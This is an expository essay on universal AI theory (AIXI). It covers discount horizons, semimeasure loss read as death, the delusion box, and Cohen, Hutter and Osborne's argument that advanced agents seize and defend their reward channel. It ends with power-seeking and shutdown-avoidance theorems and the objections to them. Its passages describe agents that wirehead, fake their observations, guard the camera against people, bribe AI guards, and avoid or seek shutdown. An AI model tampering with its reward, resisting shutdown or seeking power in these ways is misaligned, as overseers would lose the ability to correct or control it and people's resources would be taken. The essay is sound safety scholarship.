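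These results illustrate the theory, but their numbers don't fit the paper's formulas. In the hyperbolic formula, a larger $\kappa$ gives less weight to the future, yet the simulated agent became far-sighted when $\kappa$ rose. At $\kappa = 1.8$, setting off at once is worth $1000/10 = 100$, and taking one more small reward first is worth $4 + 1000/11.8 \approx 89$, so an exact planner would have set off at once. The power discounter should have done the same, because at the first step a weight of $6^{-1.01}$ makes the large reward worth about 164, against roughly 10 for seven small ones. The code may have used the parameters differently, or the search may have estimated the values inaccurately. Lamont and colleagues say that the behaviour matched the theory only with suitable search settings, and they gave the power discounter ten times as many samples as the others.

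The formula does produce procrastination when $\kappa$ is higher, though. With $\kappa = 10$ and a ten-step search, setting off at once is worth $1000/51 \approx 19.6$, and taking one more small reward first is worth $4 + 1000/61 \approx 20.4$. Delaying by two steps is worth less than either. The agent therefore plans to leave at the next step, where it faces the same choice again.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) ran a much larger test, comparing two learning agents on 50 Atari games. Both used the same hyperbolic discount, but only one was time consistent. After 40 million frames of training, with three runs per game, the consistent agent scored 40% higher on average and 18% higher in the median game. It also had access to the time, but this explains at most part of its advantage, because it still scored considerably higher than an inconsistent agent with the same information. Inconsistency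 therefore seems to hurt performance even in environments that were not designed to punish it. The comparison does not show which discount function to choose.

### Can one avoid choosing?

According to Hutter, geometric discounting still depends on a horizon, even though it gives every future reward some weight. Someone has to choose $\gamma$, and for every fixed horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Five steps are enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Raising $\gamma$ as the agent grows older would help, but it would also change the ratios between future weights and make the agent inconsistent.

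Hutter objects to giving the agent an unlimited lifetime and counting all rewards equally, because "immortal agents are lazy", or more exactly because they may never stop preparing. Suppose that $s$ consecutive days of work entitle an agent to $s^2$ days of holiday, and that only holidays carry a reward. An agent with a lifetime of 110 days does best to work for 10 and rest for 100. The best first stretch of work grows without limit as the lifetime does, so in the limit the agent works forever and earns nothing. Maximising the long-run average reward doesn't help, because any finite number of wasted days leaves the average over an infinite lifetime unchanged.

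In the long run, the choice of discount function can stop mattering. Hutter proved in 2006 that the average reward over an agent's whole life and the discounted value of its future approach the same limit, provided that both limits exist. This holds for every sequence of rewards and every discount function whose weights never increase and have a finite sum. But the limits don't always exist. Suppose an agent gets one reward of 1, then two of 0, three of 1, four of 0 and so on. The average approaches one half, and so does the discounted value if the horizon grows with age. Under geometric discounting, the value never settles. It is close to 1 at the start of each long run of ones and close to 0 at the start of each long run of zeros, because rewards after the run get almost no weight.

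Legg and Hutter considered weighting cycle $i$ by $1/i^2$ because this makes the horizon grow with the agent's age, which avoids a fixed time scale. But Legg–Hutter intelligence measures a policy's value from its first cycle, so with these weights the first cycle would carry 61% of the score and the first ten together 94%. The score would depend very little on how the agent behaves once it has become far-sighted.

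Legg and Hutter finally capped each environment's total reward at 1 instead, and describe such rewards as having "the temporal preference already factored in". The quick agent could not earn 0.9 in every cycle of such an environment, because its total would pass 1 in the second cycle. Someone has to scale the rewards down, and there are many ways to do it.

One version of the task, the fading version, multiplies the reward in cycle $k$ by $2^{-k}$. Another, the level version, divides each reward by 1,000 and gives no reward after 1,000 cycles. Both stay within the bound, so both belong to the class.

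| | Quick agent | Explorer |
|---|---|---|
| Fading version | 0.900 | 0.200 |
| Level version | 0.900 | 0.936 |

If the agents do equally well everywhere else, their ranking depends on how much these two environments weigh. The explorer loses 0.7 in the fading version and gains 0.036 in the level version, so it comes out ahead only if the level version weighs more than about 19 times as much. For that, the level version's program must be at least five bits shorter, and whether it is depends on the reference machine. The formula no longer contains a discount function, but the choice it represented is now part of choosing the machine.

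Legg and Hutter's own examples show how easy it is to build a time preference into an environment. In one, an agent earns a reward by alternating between two actions. In another, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and earn sixteen times as much on the way down. Both environments halve their rewards in every cycle, which is geometric discounting with $\gamma = 1/2$. Less than a thousandth of the possible reward is left after the tenth cycle.

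The sum over all environments also contains every other time preference. An environment that gives reward only in cycle $n$ needs a program that specifies $n$, which adds roughly $K(n)$ bits and gives the environment a weight of about $2^{-K(n)}$. Hutter had favoured these weights as a "universal discount" for AIXI, because they make the agent extremely far-sighted and let the environment imitate any greedier discount by limiting its rewards. They are a strange preference, though. On most ordinary machines, cycle 1,000,000 counts for more than cycle 731,946 because a million is easier to describe.

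Lattimore and Hutter call bounding total reward elegant and say it allows more complicated preferences about time than a discount function can express. Its disadvantage, in their view, is that whoever controls the agent can no longer explicitly adjust how short-sighted it is. The bound is also hard to justify when the environment is the real world, which need not limit an agent's total reward. Legg and Hutter replied that a separate goal system could impose the bound, for instance by geometric or harmonic discounting, but discounting would again require choosing a discount function.

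### When the threat of hell stops working

The horizon also influences how much damage a bad prior can do. Suppose a dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ holds AIXI to a policy of predicting only every third bit correctly, and AIXI has seen enough to know how the sequence continues. With a long horizon, following the policy is worth about 1/3 per step and departing from it at most 1/11, so the agent follows it.

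If the agent cares only about the next reward, then when the policy is about to guess wrong, conforming is worth nothing and guessing the other bit is still worth 1/11. The agent therefore deviates from the policy, receives a reward of 1, and learns that the punishing environment isn't real. Leike and Hutter mention this exception, writing that with a constant horizon of one step the agent is "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". They don't go through the steps, but the result agrees with the condition in their theorem, because the policy's expected value over a single step falls below $\varepsilon$ whenever its next guess is wrong.

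Leike and Hutter base their claim that AIXI succeeds at prediction with this horizon on an earlier result of Hutter's. If the agent looks only one step ahead, it always guesses the bit for which the environments that reward it, among those not yet refuted, have the largest total weight. The true environment rewards the correct bit, so whenever the agent guesses wrong, the environments that reward the wrong bit must together have at least as much weight as the true one. The missing reward then refutes them. The total weight of all environments is at most 1, so the number of errors is at most 1 divided by the weight of the true environment, or about $2^{K}$ if the shortest program for the sequence has $K$ bits.

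This argument also works for the dogmatic prior, so the short-sighted agent eventually stops obeying the dogma, but the guarantee is weak and this may happen very late. For a 20-bit program, the bound is about a million errors, compared with 20 for Solomonoff induction. The dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ cuts the true environment's weight to a twentieth, which raises the bound to about 21 million. A smaller $\varepsilon$ raises it further. Hutter suspected that much better bounds hold but couldn't prove any.

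The horizon has to be extremely short for this to happen. Suppose again that $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and that the agent knows the sequence. If it looks two steps ahead, it still departs, because conforming sometimes means two wrong guesses in a row. If it looks three steps ahead, at least one of the guesses in view is always correct. Conforming then brings a total reward of at least 1, against at most 3/11 for departing, so the agent always conforms. Under geometric discounting, any $\gamma$ above about 0.37 is enough to keep it conforming. Agents that short-sighted can't do much besides predict, and Hutter says that a one-step horizon is clearly inadequate for harder problems.

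A horizon that grows without limit can also overcome a dogmatic prior, but only for an agent that rules out irreversible mistakes. Leike's guarantee for such agents requires the horizon to keep growing. Kim and Lee's guarantee for AIQI, their agent that predicts its own returns, instead requires the effective horizon to stay bounded. They extend it from geometric discounting to time-consistent weights that fall even faster, but their proof doesn't cover power discounting, which makes an agent more far-sighted with age. No discount function meets both conditions, so the choice of discount function determines which of these guarantees the agent can have.

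## What does the reward channel decide?

A discount function fixes how much each reward counts, but not which reward is zero or where the rewards come from. The choice of zero can determine whether AIXI tries to stay alive, because some of the environments it considers may stop returning percepts. If an agent always receives a next percept, the choice doesn't affect which policy is best, because adding the same number to every reward raises the value of every policy by the same amount.

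### Missing probability

AIXI's candidate environments are programs, and some programs print a few percepts and then compute forever without printing another. No algorithm can pick out all of these programs in advance, so they stay in the class. In an environment with this defect, the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than 1. Such an environment is a semimeasure, and the missing amount is its semimeasure loss. After a history $h$ and an action $a$, the loss of environment $\nu$ is

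$$L_{\nu}(ha) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid ha),$$

where the sum runs over all possible percepts $e$. If one percept has a probability of 0.6 and the only other one has 0.3, the loss is 0.1.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets this loss as the probability that the agent dies. A policy responds to histories that end in a percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again.

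The value formula implicitly assigns death a value of 0, because a dead agent collects no further rewards. Martin and colleagues formalised this by pairing each environment $\mu$ with a second environment, $\mu'$. Wherever the probabilities in $\mu$ sum to less than 1, $\mu'$ assigns the missing probability to a special death percept, which has a reward of 0 and repeats forever. The probabilities in $\mu'$ add up to 1, yet every policy has the same value in $\mu'$ as in $\mu$, because the additional terms in the sum are all multiplied by 0. An agent that maximises value therefore treats missing probability exactly like a trap that gives a reward of 0 forever.

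### Moving the zero

Suppose that staying alive gives an agent a reward of 0.4 a step and that one available action is certain to kill it. Dying yields 0, so the agent stays alive. If we subtract 1 from every reward, living yields −0.6 a step, but dying still yields 0 because there are no rewards after death to subtract from, so the agent's best action is now to kill itself.

The same reasoning covers less drastic choices. If somebody adds a constant $c$ to every reward, the value of policy $\pi$ changes to

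$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} + c\,A^{\pi}, \qquad A^{\pi} = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma_t\, P(\text{the agent is alive at step } t).$$

The factor $A^{\pi}$ is the share of its discounted future that the agent can expect to live through. If death is impossible, $A^{\pi}$ is 1 for every policy and the shift does not change how policies rank. Otherwise, a positive $c$ favours policies that keep the agent alive longer, and a negative $c$ favours policies that lead it to die sooner. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number still leaves the ranking unchanged.

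Martin and colleagues proved two theorems about AIμ, an agent that knows its true environment $\mu$ from the start. They assume that at least one action has nonzero value, since otherwise the agent has nothing to decide.

- If rewards are bounded and never negative, AIμ never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death.
- If rewards are bounded and always negative, AIμ takes an action that leads to certain immediate death whenever one exists.

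Death is the worst outcome for the agent when rewards range from 0 to 1, as they usually do, but the best when they range from −1 to 0. Programmers don't always choose the range with this in mind. In Aslanides's maze, the agent lost a point for each step it waited in the corner, so an agent that could die in this sense would have done better to die than to wait.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the reward range as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further, and nobody would have to define in advance what counts as too competent. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous. For example, it would have a motive to prevent anyone from ever restarting it, since every further percept would bring a negative reward.

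### What AIXI learns about dying

AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate the chance of death from experience, and it can never experience its own death. Its mixture contains both the true environment $\mu$ and a safe version of $\mu$, in which the probabilities of the percepts are scaled up to add to 1. Suppose an action kills the agent half the time. Each time the agent takes this action and survives, the odds of the safe version against the true one double, because the safe version assigns survival twice the probability. After ten survivals, the odds that the action is harmless have grown by a factor of 1,024. Only one agent in 1,024 survives that long, but that agent can't observe the deaths of the others.

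Martin and colleagues proved that the true environment never becomes more probable relative to its safe version. They also proved that, with AIXI's usual prior and a computable true environment, AIXI's estimated probability of dying at the next step tends to zero while it stays alive, whether or not the environment is dangerous. As AIXI survives more risk, its actions therefore diverge further from those AIμ would take.

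The estimate concerns only the actions that the agent takes. If AIXI stands next to a cliff, with non-negative rewards and a prior that makes jumping look fatal, it never jumps. The true environment, where a jump is fatal, and the safe one, where it is not, therefore predict the same percepts and keep their relative weights. The agent becomes sure that it will go on living, but not that it would survive a jump. As with the dogmatic prior, the threat stays credible because the agent never tests it, although in this case the threat is real.

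### Ignorance instead of death

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. The defective programs are in the mixture because no algorithm can filter them out, and the missing probability may only mean that some hypotheses no longer make predictions. On this reading, the agent has no opinion about how to divide part of its probability among the possible futures, which is different from expecting the world to end.

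The theory of imprecise probability describes such a state with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Here the set contains every way of distributing the missing probability over possible continuations, so a policy has a range of expected utilities rather than one value. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, a kind of average that still works when probabilities don't add up. For the semimeasures in question it equals the lowest expected utility in the set:

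$$\oint u\, d\nu^{\pi} = \min_{p}\, \int u\, dp.$$

In this equation, $\nu^{\pi}$ is the semimeasure over histories that results when $\pi$ interacts with $\nu$, $u$ is the utility of a history, and $p$ ranges over the distributions in the set. The agent then uses the max-min rule to choose the policy with the best worst case.

If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. The max-min agent then gives every policy the same value as an agent that expects to die, so AIXI's ordinary behaviour is a special case. With other rewards, treating the end of the interaction as death or as ignorance gives different values. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one in two chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. If the end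 means death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. If the end means ignorance, the worst continuation is a reward of 1 forever, because 1 is the lowest reward. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent chooses action 2.

The table repeats the calculation after lowering both rewards by 1 and by 2.

| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Death: always 1 | Death: always 2 | Ignorance: always 1 | Ignorance: always 2 |
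|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| −1 and 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2/3 |

The agent that expects death changes its preferred action when the rewards shift down. The max-min agent prefers action 2 by 1/3 in every row, because the shift also moves the worst case. Its decisions don't depend on the zero point, so the suicidal safety device wouldn't work on it.

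They do depend on the lowest reward someone declares possible, so the max-min rule replaces one setting with another. If the range in the first row included −100, even though no action ever gave that reward, always taking action 2 would be worth −66 and the agent would play safe again.

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. An optimist could fill the gap with the best continuation and would be drawn to missing probability. One could also scale up the remaining probabilities until they add to 1, but there doesn't seem to be a canonical way to do this. They support the max-min rule by proving that a program can approximate the rule's values from below for a broad class of non-negative utilities. This is generally impossible for the death reading once rewards can be negative. The result is mathematically convenient, but it doesn't by itself make AIXI easier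 to approximate than researchers already knew.

### Receiving a number or computing one

Wyeth and Hutter's agents don't need to receive rewards. The designer supplies a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to a whole history of actions and percepts, and the agent maximises the expected value of $u$. AIXI is the special case in which $u$ adds up the discounted rewards that the environment sends, as recorded in the history. A designer who wants an agent to see as many heads as possible in the Two Coins Game can instead have $u$ count heads, without the environment sending any reward.

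Some utility functions have no optimal policy. If pressing a button for the first time at step $t$ has a utility of $1 - 1/t$, waiting one more step is always better, as it was for Hutter's immortal agents. Wyeth and Hutter rule this out by requiring $u$ to be continuous, which means that the distant future can make only a vanishing difference to the total utility. A discounted sum of bounded rewards meets this condition. The time preference must therefore be part of $u$.

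The change makes the free parameter much larger, since a designer must now assign a value to every possible history. In the post *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth presents the paper as groundwork for this and doubts that it is easy to write down a utility function that is both safe and useful.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) argues that a utility function over histories also doesn't stop an agent from deceiving itself. Ring and Orseau put a "delusion box" between the agent and an inner environment. Each action combines an ordinary action for the inner environment with a small program for the box. The box runs the program on whatever the inner environment returns and passes the result to the agent. At first the program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it at any step. The box represents anything that gives an agent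 control over its own inputs, such as access to the hardware that delivers its reward.

Ring and Orseau compare four AIXI-like agents that differ in what they maximise and how they weight the future. They assume each agent has explored enough to be fairly confident that the box exists.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the reward it receives | yes | the box can set the reward to 1 at every step |
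| Goal-seeking | reaching a goal, defined by its observations, as early as possible | yes | the box can produce the right observations sooner than the world can |
| Prediction-seeking | correct predictions of its next input | yes | the box can make the input perfectly predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | the number of possible environments it can rule out | not consistently | the output of its own program tells it little about the world |

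For the reinforcement-learning agent, they calculated how confident it has to be. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the existence of the box and $\bar{r}$ the average reward it expects without using the box if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least $p$. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar{r} + (1-p)$, which generously assumes full reward in any world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

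$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}.$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work abandons it once $p$ passes 2/3, and one that expects 0.9 does so at about 0.91. A higher reward for honest work raises this threshold but can't prevent the switch unless that reward is already perfect.

The goal-seeking agent is the most instructive of the four because it has a utility function and no reward channel, yet it still cheats. Its goal is a condition on what it observes, so the agent that counts heads in the Two Coins Game would have the box show two heads in every round. Replacing rewards with a utility function therefore doesn't help if the agent can fake the observations that the function takes as input.

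Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI, because it is the only one of the four agents with a reason to keep interacting with the world outside the delusion box. But its only goal is to learn, so it has no reason to do anything useful for people, or to avoid breaking things when it would learn from breaking them.

Hibbard's note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends a different remedy. (Wireheading means tampering with one's own reward.) The agent first builds a model of the environment from its observations, then applies its utility function to the model instead of the observations. An agent that wants real coins to land heads would work out that programming the box changes its observations but not the coins. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard replies that agents with inaccurate models have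 simpler ways to fail. If he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. Somebody must also identify which part of the model represents the coins, which is harder because AIXI's models are arbitrary programs with unlabelled parts. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) continues the search for designs that give an agent no reason to tamper.

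### When the box meets death

So far the agents risked nothing by deluding themselves. Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code, which makes the agent mortal in a different sense from the one based on semimeasure loss. In the special case they consider, the agent can only stay as it is or become a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The box alters the reward but still lets information about the world through.

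The reinforcement-learning agent gets a reward of 1 from the box at every step as long as it keeps its code, and 0 if it loses it. Its reward now depends only on whether it still exists, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent designed only to survive. Ring and Orseau make this argument about agents that already know their environment, and they expect learning agents to end up behaving similarly.

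The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents also have to survive to keep benefiting from the box, but using it replaces their whole input with a fiction, so they can no longer see threats. Before using it, they may look for a safe place or remove whatever threatens them.

The zero point also matters here. If rewards ran from −1 to 0 and destruction counted as semimeasure loss, the box could provide a reward of at most 0, the same value as death, so the deluded agent would have no reason to protect itself.

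### The message and its meaning

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent believes the delusion box exists. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would work out on its own that it could intervene in its reward, because no observation can show it that the reward was only a message about something else.

Cohen explained the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1, which assumes away the difficulty of measuring what we care about. A camera films the display, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with at least two models. The reward is the number on the box in the distal model and the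 number the camera records in the proximal model. If nobody has ever blocked the camera, both models fit the data perfectly.

The agent can compare the distal model of its reward with the model that places the source of reward at the end of the chain by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward follows the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. No such test can refute the other model, because it predicts only that the agent receives the reward it receives. From then on, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees and prevent anyone from interfering. An agent that cares only about its reward would put almost any amount of effort into a small gain in certainty, so it would keep using energy to protect the camera, including energy that people need to grow food.

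The conclusion depends on six assumptions. The table gives them in simplified form, with cases from the interview in which they could fail.

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person | a narrow system that can do its task without working out what the task is |
| It plans rationally and understands the value of information | a cautious agent that Cohen designed for the purpose |
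| It doesn't consider the distal model far more plausible from the start | a chess program, for which "I get reward for winning" is much the simpler model |
| Testing the models costs little | an agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Some available course of action would secure the reward against interference | an agent with very few possible actions |
| A far more advanced agent beats a weaker one if winning is possible | Cohen considers this one clear |

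The third assumption concerns the prior and the fourth largely concerns the horizon, so the argument depends on both of those free parameters. Suppose that honest work earns a reward of 0.8 a step, that control of the camera would earn 1, and that a test means giving up one step's reward from honest work. If the agent gives the proximal model a probability of one in a thousand, the test has an expected gain of 0.0002 for each remaining step, so it is worthwhile if the agent counts more than 4,000 future steps equally. At a probability of one in a billion, the agent would have to count more than 4 billion. A reference machine with a strong bias towards the distal model could therefore keep an agent doing honest work for a long time, and so could a short horizon.

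A designer might instead try to teach the agent the difference by blocking the camera a few times and pressing a button that means "ignore this reward". Cohen replies that the proximal model needs only a small amendment to fit these lessons, namely that the reward is the number the camera records while nobody is pressing the button. Each lesson makes the proximal model somewhat more complex, and he would like to see research on whether enough of them could make it implausible. He is less hopeful about using other AI systems as guards. If they also maximise reward, the advanced agent can offer to secure maximum reward for them too, and they have no reason to refuse.

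Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discuss several possible solutions, including myopia, risk aversion and imitation of people, and have concerns about each. None of these changes the content of the reward, because their argument already assumes that the content is perfect.

### Is reward a target or a lesson?

The AI researcher Alex Turner's popular objection is that reward shapes a system during training without becoming what the system pursues. The interviewer compared this to a breeder who keeps picking the dog that does a trick best. The later dogs do the trick well without ever having wanted a prize. Cohen answered with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it must treat something it observes, presumably the score, as evidence of what it should be trying to do, and it can interfere with anything it observes. He accepts that a narrowly trained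 system might simply want to win at chess, and he describes such a system as having an enormous built-in bias towards the distal model.

The dispute resumed in July 2026, when AIXI Labs, a new AI safety organisation, announced its research programme. Its founders believe that agents that keep learning over long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, though they say this claim needs to be made more rigorous. One of their open questions is how ideal predictors turn a semimeasure into a proper probability distribution. Cole Wyeth, who works there, had already written in *The AIXI perspective on AI safety* that nobody can be sure trained systems robustly try to maximise reward.

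A commenter on the announcement accepted that one can define a series of agents that converges to AIXI, but saw little reason to think that popular training methods produce such a series. In practice, developers use reward to elicit the behaviour they want. AIXI solves a problem in which the reward doesn't have to mean anything beyond itself, so such an agent unsurprisingly ignores what the sender of the reward intended. People also know that everything they perceive reaches them through their senses, yet they still learn what other people want.

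The commenter also said that developers now deal with the problem by first training a system on a large body of data, which may make it easier to predict how it will generalise. They then train it with reward in limited episodes, over a relatively secure channel. Short episodes are easier to judge correctly than long ones, and a system that can't reach the channel can't learn to get reward by tampering with it. According to the commenter, developers will keep this arrangement because it works, and will move to broader tasks only if training with reward continues to produce the behaviour they intend.

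Much of this objection is consistent with Cohen's argument. In short episodes, an agent gives up a lot of reward by experimenting relative to what it can gain. A secure channel removes the actions that would let the agent control its reward, and earlier training can bias the agent towards the intended meaning. Cohen says that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't tamper. The objection is therefore strong against the idea that every capable system trained with reward will behave like AIXI, but much weaker against the claim that an agent would tamper if it had a long horizon and could reach the channel.

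The remaining disagreement is about what developers will do. The commenter expects their need for a usable signal to limit how they broaden training. This assumes that they notice when the signal stops working, which is easy if an agent cheats clumsily within an episode. But if an agent is rewarded for a year's profits, as reported in accounts it can edit, developers might see no sign of a problem until the year is over.

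## When do these settings lead to power-seeking?

An agent that guards a camera so that nobody can lower its reward has begun to seek power over people. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with almost any goal would do something similar, because survival and resources help with nearly everything. This idea is called instrumental convergence. In his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith applies it to power, arguing that sufficiently strategic and intelligent agents will by default have incentives to gain and keep power, since power helps them pursue their objectives.

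Testing this claim requires a definition of power and a way of counting goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) supplied both and proved a version of the claim. Its agents know their environment from the start, so the result depends on the discount factor and the reward but not on the reference machine.

### Power at a fork in the road

The theorem concerns Markov decision processes with finitely many states. The agent always sees which state it is in, its action fixes the probabilities of the next state, and each state carries a reward. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the discounted total that the best policy earns from state $s$ under the reward function $R$. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state by averaging over many reward functions:

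$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

A state gives an agent power if an agent with a random goal can expect to do well from there. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The fraction in front keeps power on the same scale as a single reward.

Suppose an agent must choose between a state L, which it can never leave, and a hub H, from which it must move to one of three other permanent states, A, B or C. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. In L the agent gets the same reward forever, so the power of L is the average reward, 1/2. From H the agent picks the best of A, B and C. The largest of three such rewards averages 3/4, so the power of H is 3/4.

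Going left is worth $r_L/(1-\gamma)$. Going right earns the hub's reward once and the best permanent reward from then on. After multiplying both by $1-\gamma$, right is better if

$$(1-\gamma)\,r_H + \gamma \max(r_A, r_B, r_C) > r_L.$$

Since $r_L$ is uniform, the chance that it falls below some number between 0 and 1 equals that number. The share of reward functions that favour right is therefore the average of the left-hand side, which is $(1-\gamma)/2 + 3\gamma/4$, or $1/2 + \gamma/4$. This share approaches 3/4 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and is 62.5% at $\gamma = 0.5$. It falls to 1/2 for a fully myopic agent, which compares only the rewards of L and H, even though the hub has a power of 3/4 at every discount factor.

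Even far-sighted agents don't always choose the action that leads to more power. In one of the paper's examples, one action can lead to any of three final states, while another offers a shorter path to two of them. The first action leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal for only a third of reward functions, those in which the remaining final state has the highest reward. For the rest, the second action reaches the best final state sooner.

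### What "most reward functions" means

The theorem doesn't need uniform rewards. If a far-sighted agent goes left under any given reward function, swapping the rewards of L and A makes it go right, because the highest permanent reward is now there. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many rearrangements favour right as favour left. For example, permanent rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Six put the 0.9 on L, and the other eighteen put it on the right.

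Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. "Most reward functions favour right" means that in every orbit, right is strictly better for at least as many members as left is. They prove two main versions of this claim. One holds at every discount factor, but it requires the part of the environment on the right to contain a relabelled copy of the part on the left. The fork doesn't meet this condition because nothing on the left corresponds to the hub. The other version applies to agents that maximise average reward, which is the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. It only requires comparing the places where the agent can end up, and the fork meets this condition.

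Designers often model shutdown as a single permanent state, like L. Since an agent that stays on can usually end up in many other states, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. The same applies in Pac-Man, where running into a ghost leads to one "game over" state and staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions on Pac-Man's states don't resemble the game's score, but they still favour not dying immediately.

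Turner and colleagues' theorem covers agents that act optimally in finite environments they can fully observe, and they deny having proved that a superintelligent system would seek power. The step from avoiding shutdown to amassing resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture. Turner later objected that trained systems need not pursue their reward, which doesn't invalidate the proof but makes it less clear how the theorem applies to such systems.

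### Describing the outcomes differently

The theorem relies on counting states, so the result depends on what one counts as a state. The table shows the share of reward functions for which a far-sighted agent goes right. Rewards are independent and uniform except in the last row.

| Version of the fork | Share that favours right |
|---|---|
| One permanent state on the left, three on the right | 3/4 |
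| Three on the left, and the agent chooses among them | 1/2 |
| Three on the left, and chance picks one | 5/6 |
| Nine on the left, and the agent chooses among them | 1/4 |
| One on the left with a reward from 0 to 1; rewards on the right from 0 to 1/2 | 3/8 |

Suppose L means that the agent is switched off, and we split L into three versions by the colour of the standby light. If the agent can choose the colour, left now offers as many endings as right. If chance chooses it, going left is worth the average of three rewards, which rarely beats the best of the three on the right. If the agent doesn't care about the colour, all three versions have the same reward and the share is 3/4 again. So a finer description changes the result only if we also assume that the agent might care about the difference.

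In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) turns this into an objection. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A defender could accept this, but then developers could easily remedy the danger by teaching their systems about Dreamland. A defender could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second answer, but it means no longer counting states as if each might matter equally, which is what made shutdown look unattractive.

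The objection succeeds against an argument that only counts states. It does not refute the narrower claim that an agent will tend to avoid shutdown if it cares about many differences that it can make only while running, but that claim depends on what the agent cares about.

The last row of the table changes the distribution over rewards. If the designer lets L be worth up to 1 and everything else at most 1/2, left is best for 5/8 of reward functions. Most rearrangements of this distribution still favour right, because giving the wider range to A, B or C favours right. But the designer didn't choose among the rearrangements at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely than others. They add that designers try to specify good rewards, though it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

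Utility can also depend on whole histories instead of states. Suppose the agent presses one of three buttons at each of ten steps after the fork. The buttons move it freely among A, B and C if it went right, and do nothing if it went left. If rewards attach to states, a far-sighted agent on the right goes to whichever state has the highest reward and stays there, so right is still best for about 3/4 of reward functions. If every sequence of observations has its own random utility, right offers $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences and left only one, so right is best for all but about one in 59,000 utility functions. But if utility also depends on the agent's actions, different button presses on the left produce different histories, even though they have no effect. Left then offers 59,049 histories too, so right is best for exactly 1/2 of utility functions.

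Power-seeking is therefore strongest for random goals about everything the agent observes, and it disappears for random goals that also cover what the agent does. The general utility functions that Wyeth and Hutter proposed for AIXI cover both observations and actions. An agent with a completely random utility function of this kind would mostly appear to twitch. People are unlikely to give an agent such a goal, though, and going right regains its advantage if the goal ignores idle button presses.

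### From useful to pursued

Almost everybody in this debate accepts that power would be useful to have. Gallow and Thorstad object to the next step.

 

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on its drawbacks, the chance of failure and the alternatives. Defenders of the power-seeking argument sometimes reply that the drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence. But a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires, which the argument was supposed to leave open.

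Thorstad adds that agents have several goals at once. Money would serve many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many agents would want power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it. The theorem doesn't show this, since "power" there means the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could want that ability in order to save the whales. Avoiding shutdown would explain why a system trying to take over is hard to stop, but not why it would want to take over.

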